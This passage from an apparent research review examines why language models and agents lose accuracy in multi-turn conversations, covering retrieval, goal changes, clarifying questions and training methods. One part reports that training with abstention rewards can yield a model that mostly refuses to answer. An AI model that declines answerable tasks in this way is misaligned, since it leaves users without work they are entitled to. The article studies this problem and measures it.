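Rephrasing did little harm to HippoRAG, ToG-2 and LightRAG, which all begin by having a language model extract names or keywords from the query. For example, one test question concerns a novel, a Stanley Kubrick film and an album that sampled the film. The extraction step should produce "Stanley Kubrick" and the album's title whether the user asks the question in one sentence or in four chatty ones. HippoRAG2 also searches a graph but matches the text of the query directly, and rephrasing lowered its score by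 7.1 points. The extraction step therefore seems to matter more than the graph. Handa and Azad didn't try adding the step to a method that lacks it, which would have given stronger evidence.

### Why restating the question helps only some methods

Recap and snowball also work better with retrieval methods that extract names or keywords. In the original study, which didn't use retrieval, both recovered only part of the loss. Handa and Azad repeated them with three models, using the latest message as the search query. Recap recovered 92 to 123% of the loss with the three retrieval methods that extract names or keywords, but only 7 to 39% with the other four. Snowball recovered 94 to 117% with those three and 38 to 49% with Dense, RAPTOR and HippoRAG2. With BM25, snowball lowered scores below those of the plain conversation.

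In this set-up, the recap message, which restates the requirements for the model, is also the search query. Its text is almost the same as the list in the concatenated condition, so a method that searches badly with the list will also search badly with the recap. BM25 found fewer useful passages with the recap than with the last message of the ordinary conversation.

Developers can avoid this by giving the recap to the model and sending the search engine a separate query written for searching. Handa and Azad did not test such query rewriting, but IBM researchers did in *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), using 110 conversations that people had held with a RAG assistant. When a user asked who the CEO of Apple was and then typed "its address?", a model rewrote the message as "What is the address of Apple Inc?" With all three search methods tested, the rewritten queries found more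 relevant passages than the latest message alone.

In the IBM tests, searching with the whole conversation, or even a few turns, did worse than searching with only the latest message, because the search kept returning the same passages. But Handa and Azad found that using the whole history worked better for every method except BM25. The conversations probably explain the difference. Each message in the IBM tests usually asked something new, so including old messages returned passages about old topics, while Handa and Azad's users were always describing one question. So a fixed rule about how much history to include will fail in some conversations. Rewriting the latest message is more flexible because it can take from the history only what is relevant to that message.

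A follow-up paper, *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), measured the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top five results. Rewriting messages raised that share from 29% to 36% with BM25 and from 40% to 49% with Elser, the best search method tested. With Elser, the share rose most for messages that made no sense on their own (39% to 52%), but it also rose for self-contained ones (40% to 46%).

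A small model may not be able to write these queries without training. Coelho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search*, tested query rewriting for BM25 on conversations that often change topic. The score is 100 if the right passage always comes first, 50 if it always comes second, and so on. The user's raw message scored 2.1, a single rewrite by the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 3.2, and one by the larger Qwen3-32B scored 12.2. After training, the 4B model scored 41.4 when it could run up to five searches per message and see the results of each before writing the next query. On a second dataset, the untrained 4B model's single rewrites scored slightly lower than the raw messages.

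### Finding the evidence and using it

Better searching can't remove the whole loss. Handa and Azad compared pairs of runs in which the model found every passage it needed, both when it was given the complete question at once and when the question was spread over a conversation. The conversations still scored 11.6 points lower (62.1 against 73.7). They conclude that models struggle to combine evidence that arrives over several turns.

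The conversation setup may also contribute. According to the paper, the model receives all earlier messages and replies at each turn, but only the passages from the current search. A passage found at turn two is therefore missing at turn four unless the model repeated its content in a reply or the software found it again. When the software searched with only the latest message, all the searches together found 61.0% of the needed passages, but the final search found only 43.2%. A search with the complete question found 56.7%. Developers should consider keeping useful passages in the context from turn to turn, though the study didn't test this.

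A developer who looks only at average scores can miss a loss of reliability. When the software searched with the whole conversation history, Gemma-4-31B's average score dropped only 0.7 points, from 44.3 to 43.6. But its unreliability nearly doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0, as its good runs got better and its bad runs got worse.

A system that loses few points in conversation can also still score poorly. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points and still finished at 52.0, well ahead of Gemma. Of the seven search methods, LightRAG lost the least but finished at 34.2, while HippoRAG2 lost the most and finished highest, at 43.8. It makes more sense to choose a model and a search method by their scores in conversation, including on bad runs, than by how little they lose.

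More elaborate searching did not solve the problem either. In Plan-on-Graph, a language model breaks the question into parts, explores the graph step by step and decides after each step whether it has enough evidence. With the complete question, it scored 33.4, about the same as keyword search. It lost only 2.0 points when it had the whole history, but 10 points when it had only the latest message. Retrieval for a whole conversation took an average of 47.5 model calls, compared with 6.9 for ToG-2.

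These results come mostly from models with their reasoning mode switched off, so newer models running at their usual settings may combine evidence better.

### Agents whose users change the goal

The users in the RAG experiment only added information. In July 2026, Tack and colleagues described a test in which users also change their minds, as in Intent-Eval, and move to a different task. A user looking for a restaurant in New York might reveal that they are vegan, revise the location to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking a table. Each conversation has an opening request and two changes of each kind, for seven turns in total.

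The researchers built every conversation backwards from an existing test problem. The user's final request is always the original problem, so the benchmark's own scoring still works. They used 200 arithmetic problems, 100 database questions, 100 difficult search questions and 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a real software bug and pass the project's tests. Each cell gives the percentage solved from a single complete request, then the percentage solved in conversation:

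| Model | Arithmetic | Database | Search | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
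| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The arithmetic results are the most striking because every model solved nearly all the problems when it got them in one message. The SWE-Bench results are less certain, since GPT-5.5's fall from 86% to 80% is only three tasks out of 50.

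A control experiment with GPT-5.1 shows that additional changes lowered the score, not additional turns alone. The model scored 87.0% in four-turn arithmetic conversations with one change of each kind. It scored 87.5% when the user merely repeated themselves for three more turns, and 82.0% when the same seven turns contained more changes.

Switching tasks usually lowered scores the most. After two switches alone, GPT-5.5 scored 87.5% on arithmetic and 65% on database questions, compared with 97% and 77% after two revisions. On search, however, it scored 62% after two switches but only 46% when the user revealed the details gradually. Search agents may therefore benefit more from getting all the clues early than from avoiding task switches.

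### The three zeros on SWE-Bench

GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 solved none of the 50 programming tasks in conversation, but solved between 56% and 84% from a single request. An inability to fix bugs is therefore unlikely to explain all three models' failures. Tack and colleagues limited agents to 100 tool calls per turn and report that several, including GPT-5.1, easily used up the limit or ran out of time.

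They raised the limit to 200 calls for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which hit it more often, and those two models scored 72% and 76%. They did not raise it for the three models that scored zero, so it's unclear how many tasks those would have solved with more calls. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 had the same limit as those three and scored between 62% and 84%. GPT-5.1 solved 50% of tasks when the user only revealed details and 62% when the user only revised them, but none once the user switched tasks.

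The agents used their tool calls poorly. Fewer than four in 100 ran code, ran tests or applied edits, and the rest looked through files. The scores of zero are best read as failures to finish within this test's limits. They are weak evidence of how often these models would fail with a patient user and no limit.

### Reminding the agent of the current goal

Tack and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-5.5, using only the database questions. One added a sentence to each later message telling the model to list all the conditions from the conversation that applied, then answer. The other added a correct statement of the current goal and conditions. For example, if the user had asked for a list of bank customers and then wanted the count instead, the added statement gave the new goal as the number of customers who were female, born before 1950 and in the district of Sokolov.

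Both remedies helped. In conversations with two task switches, the correct statement raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single complete request. Unlike snowball, the correct statement leaves out withdrawn values and conditions from an earlier task.

A real application would do worse, because its software has to work out the current goal and will sometimes get it wrong. The remaining gap may come from the old conversation still being in the context, but the researchers didn't test this with a fresh model call.

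### When to confirm the goal

The value of a question depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a necessary detail from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points in the work. The table covers cases where the goal itself was unclear, on three benchmarks. It gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

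| When the agent learned the goal | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80 | 83 | 20 |
| 10% of the way through | 78 | 86 | 11 |
| 30% | 50 | 81 | 8 |
| 50% | 44 | 67 | 10 |
| 70% | 39 | 81 | 8 |
| 90% | 39 | 71 | 12 |
| Never | 40 | 46 | 12 |

On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that involve using tools, learning the goal late was no better than never learning it. The tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the way through" means after the first or second action. On the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, late information still helped a good deal. TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, was so hard for the agents that timing made no clear difference.

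Gulati and colleagues advise agents to confirm the goal within the first few actions and say that questions about missing inputs, such as which data source to use, can wait until about halfway. But the evidence for waiting is weak. On MCP-Atlas, agents succeeded 46% of the time when a missing input was supplied 10% of the way through, but only 36% of the time when it was supplied 30% or 50% of the way through. That is barely above the 33% success rate when it was never supplied. An agent that already knows an input is missing therefore has little reason to delay asking for it.

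Developers can't count on models to ask questions in time. When the researchers let agents ask them on TheAgentCompany's tasks, GPT-5.2 did so in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. So the software should trigger the check itself.

The best times for an agent to confirm the user's goal are before the first tool call on an unclear request, after the user seems to have switched tasks, and before any action that is hard to undo. Added details and simple revisions rarely need confirmation, since GPT-5.1 almost always understood them in the tests by Tack and colleagues. For a quick, reversible action, such as a read-only database query, the agent can state the goal above the result and let the user correct it. It should wait for the user's approval before rewriting files or sending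 emails.

*CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, filters out needless questions. It generates programs based on different possible answers to a question and drops the question if the programs all behave the same way. The same test works informally for other agents. For example, a travel-booking agent doesn't need to ask whether a trip is for business if it would book the same train either way.

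### Why more tool calls don't help by themselves

The SWE-Bench agents could make up to 700 tool calls over a seven-turn conversation, but most agents still did worse than when they got the complete request at once. Every call adds text to the context, and calls made for an abandoned goal add text that is no longer relevant.

Other agents stop long before they reach their limit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro difficult web-search questions. The model averaged about 14 searches whether its limit was 30 or 100, and answered 10.5% of the questions correctly with the lower limit and 12.6% with the higher one. When the software showed it how much of its budget remained, it reached 12.8% with a limit of only 10. The differences in accuracy are small, but the model clearly wasn't using the extra searches. Showing the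 remaining budget takes very little work to add, and it might also help agents that keep searching until they reach their limit, though this experiment didn't test that.

Tools can make results worse. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models make 20 edits in a row to work documents. Four models scored 6 points lower on average at preserving the documents when they could read files, write files and run code than when they wrote out the new version themselves. With tools, they made 8 to 12 tool calls per edit and read two to five times as much text. The researchers used basic tools and say that a better-designed agent might do better.

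Handing the search to a second model keeps the main conversation short, but the main model can introduce guesses into the instructions it writes. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that searched the web themselves with agents that had to go through a helper model. On facts too recent for the models to have learned in training, agents that searched directly got 75% right, and those that always delegated got 66%. In one case, the user wanted the release year of a book called *The Calamity Club*, but the main model's instructions were to look for a film of that name. Including the user's own words with the instructions could help the helper catch such a mistake.

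## Training and testing models for multi-turn reliability

Prompts, rewrites and resets are workarounds for models that get lost in multi-turn conversations. Laban and colleagues want companies to fix the problem in the models themselves, and they set three targets. A model should have similar aptitude in single-turn and multi-turn conversations, keep its multi-turn unreliability below 15 points, and do both at the normal temperature of 1. They include the temperature condition because a reliable model should cope with the small variations in wording that normal sampling produces.

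In the sharded condition, no model in the study came close to an unreliability below 15 points. Scores ranged from 44 for Command A to 63 for Phi-4. Even with complete instructions, only four of the 15 models scored below 15: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What a score below 15 requires

If a model attempts each instruction ten times on a right-or-wrong task, an instruction with at least two successes and at least two failures has an unreliability of 100. For the average to be below 15, fewer than 15 instructions in 100 can have results this mixed. A model with the same chance of success on every instruction would have to get just over 94% of its runs right to meet that target.

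A benchmark average can't show whether a model meets this standard. A model can average 80% by failing the same 20 tasks out of 100 every time, in which case developers can identify those tasks and pass them to a person. Another model with the same average might have an 80% chance of solving each task. Its unreliability would be about 65, and any user could get a wrong answer to any request.

Low unreliability isn't enough either, because a model that fails every time has an unreliability of 0. The targets therefore include aptitude as well.

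### A test for a product team

A team can apply the study's method to its own product:

1. **Choose the tasks.** Pick requests with at least three requirements, where a late requirement changes the whole answer and a program can check the result. Aim for about 100 of each kind, as in the study.
2. **Split them into shards.** Put the goal first and make sure the other shards make sense in any order. A language model can write the first draft, but a person should review every one.
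3. **Check that nothing got lost.** Run the original instruction, the list of shards and a shuffled list ten times each. Drop the task if either list scores below 80% of the original.
4. **Run the test.** Run the full, concatenated and sharded versions about ten times each, with the product's normal temperature, system prompt and tools.
5. **Report three numbers for each condition.** These are average performance, aptitude and unreliability.

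Step 4 should use new runs. If the team reuses the runs from task selection, the concatenated scores will be slightly too high, because the team has already dropped the tasks with low concatenated scores.

A product team should score both the last reply and the best attempt, because a user who gets five drafts usually can't tell that the third was correct.

The researchers needed about three hours of manual work per 100 instructions. Their main experiment cost about 2.5 cents per conversation, or roughly $5,000 in total. At that rate, testing 100 instructions in three conditions, with ten runs each, would cost about $75, and the checks in step 3 would add about another $75. Testing agents that make many tool calls will cost far more. Microsoft has published the benchmark code, so a team doesn't have to build its own simulator.

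Here are invented results for an office assistant that books meetings. Each cell gives the number of successes in ten runs:

| Request | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a room | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Move a meeting | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Invite a team | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Set up a weekly series | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Find a time that suits everyone | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average performance** | 96 | 92 | 60 |
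| **Aptitude** | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| **Unreliability** | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The concatenated average is 96% of the full average, so rewording explains little of the drop to 60. Three of the sharded requests succeed on some runs and fail on others, which accounts for the unreliability of 60. The last request never succeeds in sharded form, although the model always solves it from a list. The team should read those ten conversations first, since a consistent failure is easier to trace.

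The five tasks here illustrate the arithmetic, but they are too few to base a decision on. If the room booking had failed twice in the sharded condition, unreliability would have risen from 60 to 80. The result can also depend on how the software calculates percentiles. For nine successes and one failure, the default method in NumPy, a Python library, gives an unreliability of 10, while other methods give 0 or 100. The team should choose one method and use it throughout.

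It should also repeat the test whenever the model changes. Laban and colleagues warn that nobody will be able to repeat their exact experiments once providers retire the models.

### How far to trust a simulated user

The test depends on a program that plays the user. Laban and colleagues checked theirs by reading a sample of conversations on the four right-or-wrong tasks. (The sample size is given as 200 in the text but 100 in the caption of the results.) The simulated user revealed exactly one complete shard in 96% of its messages. The software correctly identified the type of reply the model had given in 95% of cases and extracted the answer correctly in 97%. Many of these errors were harmless, and the researchers judged 97.8% of the conversations valid. Even if they read only 100 conversations, the true share of invalid ones would be no more than about 7% after allowing for sampling error,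 far too low to explain a 39% loss.

Chen and colleagues ran a larger check for Intent-Eval, reading 2,345 user messages from 500 conversations. Of the 2,317 messages that were supposed to reveal part of the task, 98.6% did so properly. The other 33 could have affected at most 33 conversations, or 6.6% of the total.

These checks show that the programs followed their instructions, but the instructions describe an odd kind of user. Intent-Eval's prompt, adapted from the original study's, calls the user "inherently lazy" and in a hurry. The simulated user has to answer briefly and never ask a question, whereas real people ask questions, paste in long documents and forget things.

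Most simulations of multi-turn conversations ask a model trained as a helpful assistant to act as the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that such models play users poorly, and that better assistants make worse simulated users. Real users phrase requests in their own ways, put in partial effort and refine what they want as they go, so the researchers trained separate "user language models" to imitate them.

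With these models simulating the user, GPT-4o's performance in coding and mathematics conversations dropped from 74.6% to 57.4%. This supports the original authors' view that their test was too easy. However, a simulated user who leaves out a necessary fact would also lower the score, so a harder test isn't necessarily more realistic. Naous and colleagues do report that their models matched human behaviour better than earlier simulators did.

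The medical study by Bean and colleagues also supports this, because simulated patients got better results than people did. It did not include the sharded tasks, so it can't show how much performance on them would drop with real people.

A product team can compare its simulated results with those of real people by giving a few people the complete tasks on paper and asking them to get each one done through the chat in their own words. If people succeed much less often, the team can read their transcripts to see which facts they left out or which questions they misunderstood. In that case, the simulated test would still be useful for comparing two versions of the product, but not for predicting how many customers will succeed.

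### Training a model to let go of its earlier answers

Developers who can retrain a model have several methods available. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targets "contextual inertia", a model's habit of sticking to its previous reasoning after the user has supplied new facts or corrections. In the paper's example, a model suggests hailing a ride. When the user changes the budget, the model keeps the plan and proposes a carpool, although the user is in a hurry.

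The researchers had GPT-4o compare each final answer with the reply before it. The two were usually very similar, and about equally so whether the earlier conversation had led to a right or a wrong answer. GPT-4o also traced 70 to 90% of wrong final answers to earlier replies.

That range probably overstates how much a developer could gain by removing the old replies. The researchers examined only problems that the model usually solved from a single message, and they relied on GPT-4o to judge what had gone wrong. In the history-replacement experiments, removing the old replies recovered only a small part of the loss.

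Their training method uses the model's own single-turn ability as an "anchor":

1. Split arithmetic problems into pieces and record the model's conversations about them.
2. Keep only the conversations in which the model does worse than it does with the complete problem.
3. Have the model write several different final answers to each one.
4. Reward each answer for being correct, and also for resembling what the original model would write if it had the complete problem.
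5. Adjust the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely.

The reward for an answer is:

R = V + S / G, where S = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and G is the number of answers in the group. Each p is the probability that the original model, given the complete problem, assigns to one token of the answer. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, S is about 0.71. In a group of eight, a correct answer with this S would score 1.09, while no wrong answer could score more than 0.125. Correctness therefore matters most, and the anchor mainly separates answers that are equally correct.

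The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. In the last column, the user starts with a complete problem containing wrong facts and then corrects them:

| Model | Arithmetic in pieces | Code in pieces | Arithmetic with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 → 71.5 | 22.0 → 25.6 | 60.3 → 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 → 85.7 | 31.2 → 35.0 | 66.9 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 → 90.3 | 37.0 → 55.2 | 81.4 → 89.8 |
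| Llama 3.2-3B | 47.0 → 64.9 | 14.0 → 20.5 | 58.5 → 64.0 |

The models trained only on arithmetic, so the gains on code are encouraging. But much of the improvement doesn't depend on the anchor. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of conversations, rewarding only correct answers, produced about 70% of the average gain.

The anchor may be more valuable where no program can check the answer. Models trained with only the anchor did about as well as models also rewarded for correctness. But the method can only bring out what a model can already do with a complete request, and it doesn't teach the model to ask for missing facts.

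### Letting the model teach itself

*Found in Conversation*, by three Stanford researchers, also relies on the model's ability to solve a task when it is given all the facts at once. The model is first trained on example conversations in which it waits or asks for a missing detail, then answers once it has everything. On its own, this step tends to make a model wait too long.

The researchers then run two copies of the model. The "teacher", a frozen copy of the original, receives the whole task as a list. The "student" receives the same facts in conversation. At each token of the final answer, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token. If these are p and q, it measures the difference as:

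D(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and D is zero when the two copies give identical probabilities. Training adjusts the student to reduce D, which gives it guidance at every token, whereas a reward for a correct answer gives it a single score at the end.

These are the average arithmetic scores, along with the results of simply instructing the untrained model to wait until the user had stated every necessary fact:

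| Model | List in one message | In pieces, untrained | In pieces, told to wait | In pieces, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 29.4 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 31.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 54.1 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 61.3 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 |

The training closed 75 to 100% of the gap, while the instruction made three of the five models worse. Four of the models also wrote 17 to 33% less text per conversation. The smallest model improved, but its score with the list fell from 60.2 to 52.6.

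Both stages of the training were necessary. Llama 3.1-8B scored 55.6 after the practice conversations alone. Adding the second stage raised its score to 60.0 when the earlier replies were prewritten, and to 71.7 when the model wrote them itself. The trained models also rarely waited too long to answer. After training, Llama 3.1-8B never attempted an answer in 3.3% of conversations, down from 22.2%.

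Training Llama 3.2-3B in the usual way to copy the larger Llama 3.1-8B lowered its score from 39.2 to 30.7. A larger model is evidently a poor teacher for this purpose if it also gets lost in conversation.

The trained Llama 3.1-8B also performed almost as well when users gave wrong values and later corrected them. It solved the problem in 69.5% of those conversations, compared with 71.0% when users made no mistakes. This test covered only 20 problems.

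### Intent-OPSD

This kind of training is harder when users change their minds, because a list of everything they said would include requirements that no longer apply, and the teacher could pass on the wrong task. Intent-OPSD, the training method that Chen and colleagues developed alongside Intent-Eval, gives the frozen teacher only the current task. If a user suggests buying two bags of onions instead of four, the teacher's prompt includes two bags if the user accepts the change and four if the user rejects it. The student reads the whole conversation, including the suggestion, and learns to match the teacher's final answer.

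The researchers trained four open models on four kinds of task, using between 201 and 455 training tasks for each combination. The average score rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, a gain of 10.8 points. They also trained the same models to imitate the teacher's correct written answers, which is cheaper and simpler:

| Conversation | Untrained | Imitating written answers | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts spread over turns | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
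| With clarification | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| With an accepted change | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| With a rejected change | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |

Intent-OPSD helped least with rejected changes, the problem where it is most clearly needed. Simple imitation did slightly better there. Qwen3-8B even got worse at arithmetic after a rejected change, dropping from 37.9% to 23.3%.

The average gain also varied by task, from 21.5 points for API calls to 12.1 for database queries, 7.6 for arithmetic and only 2.0 for code. The researchers suggest that a model can follow the right requirements when writing a program and still make a mistake in the program's logic.

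### Rewards for waiting

Laban and colleagues cite a study of conversation logs by Omar Shaikh and colleagues, in which humans were 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions. Training that rewards only correct answers can encourage models to guess, because a guess might earn a reward that waiting would not.

In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced RLAAR, a training method that adds a reward for declining to answer. It starts with complete problems to measure the model's baseline reward. It then splits problems into two pieces, and adds another piece whenever the model's recent rewards reach 80% of the baseline, up to five pieces. In about a tenth of the training conversations, the software leaves out some facts and rewards the model only if its last reply contains the word "Abstain".

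When the task came in pieces, Qwen3-8B kept 62.6% of its concatenated score before training and 75.1% after. Training also raised the rate at which it recognised unanswerable questions from 33.5% to 73.4%. Without such training, GPT-4.1 recognised them in 33.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 35.6%. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers left its retention almost unchanged at 62.7%, which again suggests that stronger models' answers are poor training data for this purpose.

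The amount of practice at abstaining has to be small. The researchers varied it on Qwen3-1.7B:

| Conversations with missing facts | Share of concatenated score kept | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

At 50%, the model had mostly learned to abstain. Abstaining is easier to learn than solving problems, so a developer who tracks only the abstention score could mistake a nearly useless model for a careful one.

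RLAAR and the anchor method did about equally well on Qwen2.5-7B, which kept 76.4% of its concatenated score with RLAAR and 74.4% with the anchor. RLAAR was better on code and database queries, and its training had included code. The anchor was better on arithmetic and API calls. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues told their anchor-trained model that it could abstain, it kept 77.3%. The two approaches may therefore work well together, although abstaining can't help a user who makes a complete but mistaken request and corrects it later.

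### Rewards for the whole conversation

A model that says only "Abstain" leaves the user to work out what is missing. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a reward that encourages more useful replies by looking at what happens afterwards. The software simulates several ways the conversation could continue after a reply, scores each complete conversation against the user's goal, and averages the results:

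Reward for a reply = average score of (conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)

If the user asks how long Jay needs to make his snowballs, a question about Jay's speed gets a higher reward than a confident guess when it leads the simulated conversations to the right answer sooner, even though the guess may look like the better reply. The developer has to supply a good simulated user and a sensible way to score whole conversations, so this method has the same weakness as the simulated tests.

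*CollabLLM* did not improve accuracy when Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested it on tasks delivered in pieces. Llama 3.1-8B scored 44.3% on arithmetic without special training, 43.3% with CollabLLM and 65.4% with their own anchor method. On code, the scores were 22.3%, 21.4% and 30.9%. CollabLLM used about 8% fewer tokens than the model without special training on arithmetic and 11% fewer on code. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method. Their simulated user also supplied the facts whether or not the model asked for them, so asking good questions had little chance to improve accuracy.

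### From small open models to commercial chatbots

All these training results come from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The anchor experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, RLAAR used 1.7 to 8 billion, and *Found in Conversation* used 3 to 14 billion. Intent-OPSD's largest model was the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The RLAAR team also switched off the reasoning mode of its Qwen3 models, so its results may not carry over to models that reason at length before replying.

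A company that rents a closed model can't apply the self-teaching methods itself, because they require access to the model's weights and its full token probabilities, but it can use the sharded test to compare suppliers.

Researchers at Amazon and Tencent helped develop some of these methods, but that doesn't show that either company uses them to train its commercial assistants. OpenAI's 2025 statements about long conversations were about its safeguards, not accuracy on tasks like these.

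The main results in all these papers are averages or ratios, so they don't show whether any trained model meets the target of unreliability below 15. *Found in Conversation* ran every test problem ten times at a temperature of 1, which is enough to calculate unreliability.
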